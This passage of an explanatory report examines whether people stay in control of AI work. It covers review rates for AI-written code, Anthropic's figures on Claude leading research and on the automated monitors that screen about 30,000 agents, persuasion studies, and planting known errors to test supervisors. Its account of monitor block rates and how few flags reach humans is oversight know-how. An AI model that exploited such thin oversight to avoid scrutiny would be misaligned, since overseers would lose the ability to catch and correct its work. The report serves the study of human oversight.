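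Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes, so the AI reviewers may have done a good job. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and maintenance problems. The measures also can't show whether anyone at the company still understands the code. The study covered one company with unlimited access to AI tools, but *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a similar problem in open-source projects, where most changes made by people and AI together received no explicit review.

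### AI research as a test case

Control matters most in AI research because mistakes there could affect every later model. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calculated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. One level below, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at these two levels, and the lower one was still much more common. Anthropic found no full autonomy in any area it measured.

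When Claude leads a task, a person still sets the overall goal and can stop the work, but Claude makes most of the other choices. How much the person understands depends on how closely they supervise, and the 26% figure doesn't measure supervision.

Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how hard it is for people to keep control. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed agents' records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so people see much more than those 50 cases, but the company clearly relies on AI to decide which problems most need human attention.

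Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had reported that human code review was already the bottleneck at Anthropic. This suggests people are still checking the code, but it also gives the company a reason to have them check less.

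*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI research repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

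Colleagues reviewed less than 30% of the changes made by people who ran fleets of agents. They had reviewed only about half of this group's changes in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, oversight was weakest where one person directed many agents, and a small staff would have to work that way to run a largely automated laboratory.

### Where people still push back

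People seem to examine some of AI's work closely and ignore the rest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. They may have been more suspicious of AI, or its code may have needed more correction, but either way they did not simply approve it. The same paper also cites evidence that many AI-written changes get no review at all.

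At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of proposed code changes that developers accepted fell from 91% to 85%. The people who proposed the changes probably abandoned some of the rest themselves, but that is also a way to reject an AI's work.

Developers check AI reviewers too. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Two-thirds edited, verified or discussed such comments, or left some out. But 79% also used AI to understand the changes or guide their review. This can make unfamiliar code much easier to judge, though a reviewer who relies on an AI's summary may miss what it leaves out.

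### What helps people keep control

Forming a view before seeing the AI's might help an individual keep control, as well as helping to keep a group's judgements independent. All the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data did this, so the results can't show whether the order helped. Working in this order does leave a record of when people changed their minds and whether they were right to.

Slowing the AI down has clearer support. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write about as briefly and slowly as a human debater, its persuasive advantage disappeared. They also gave 43 debaters eight hours to practise against the AI and study its answers, but this didn't significantly improve the debaters' persuasiveness. The debaters were learning to persuade, though, and learning to resist persuasion might be easier. Even the slower AI was as persuasive as the trained debaters, and most organisations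 would be reluctant to give up the speed they adopted AI for.

Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations and divided work to better performance, which isn't the same as control. A persuasive explanation can lead someone to approve a bad plan, and a person who does one part of a job may lose track of the rest.

Margondai and colleagues review studies that combined simulations with data from 557 decision-makers in organisations. Features that made an AI more transparent helped people judge how far to trust it, but also made some people feel less autonomous, depending on their personality. The review also covers debates between AI systems, which raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% in tests where the debaters had information the judges lacked. The benefit shrank or disappeared in other settings.

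An organisation can also test directly whether its supervisors are in control. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and counting how many of them the supervisors catch. The city could add 100 plainly unsuitable matches to the housing officer's work over a month. If she rejected only 30, the city would know her veto was mostly a formality. It could then reduce her caseload and test again.

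Few rules on human oversight are that specific. A 2022 survey of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms concluded that people largely couldn't do what the policies expected, and that such policies could create a false sense of security. Margondai and colleagues want regulators to set standards for how many errors people catch, instead of just requiring someone to be present. But tests of this kind can include only errors that somebody already recognises, so a supervisor might catch all of them and still approve a plan with a flaw that nobody in the organisation understands.
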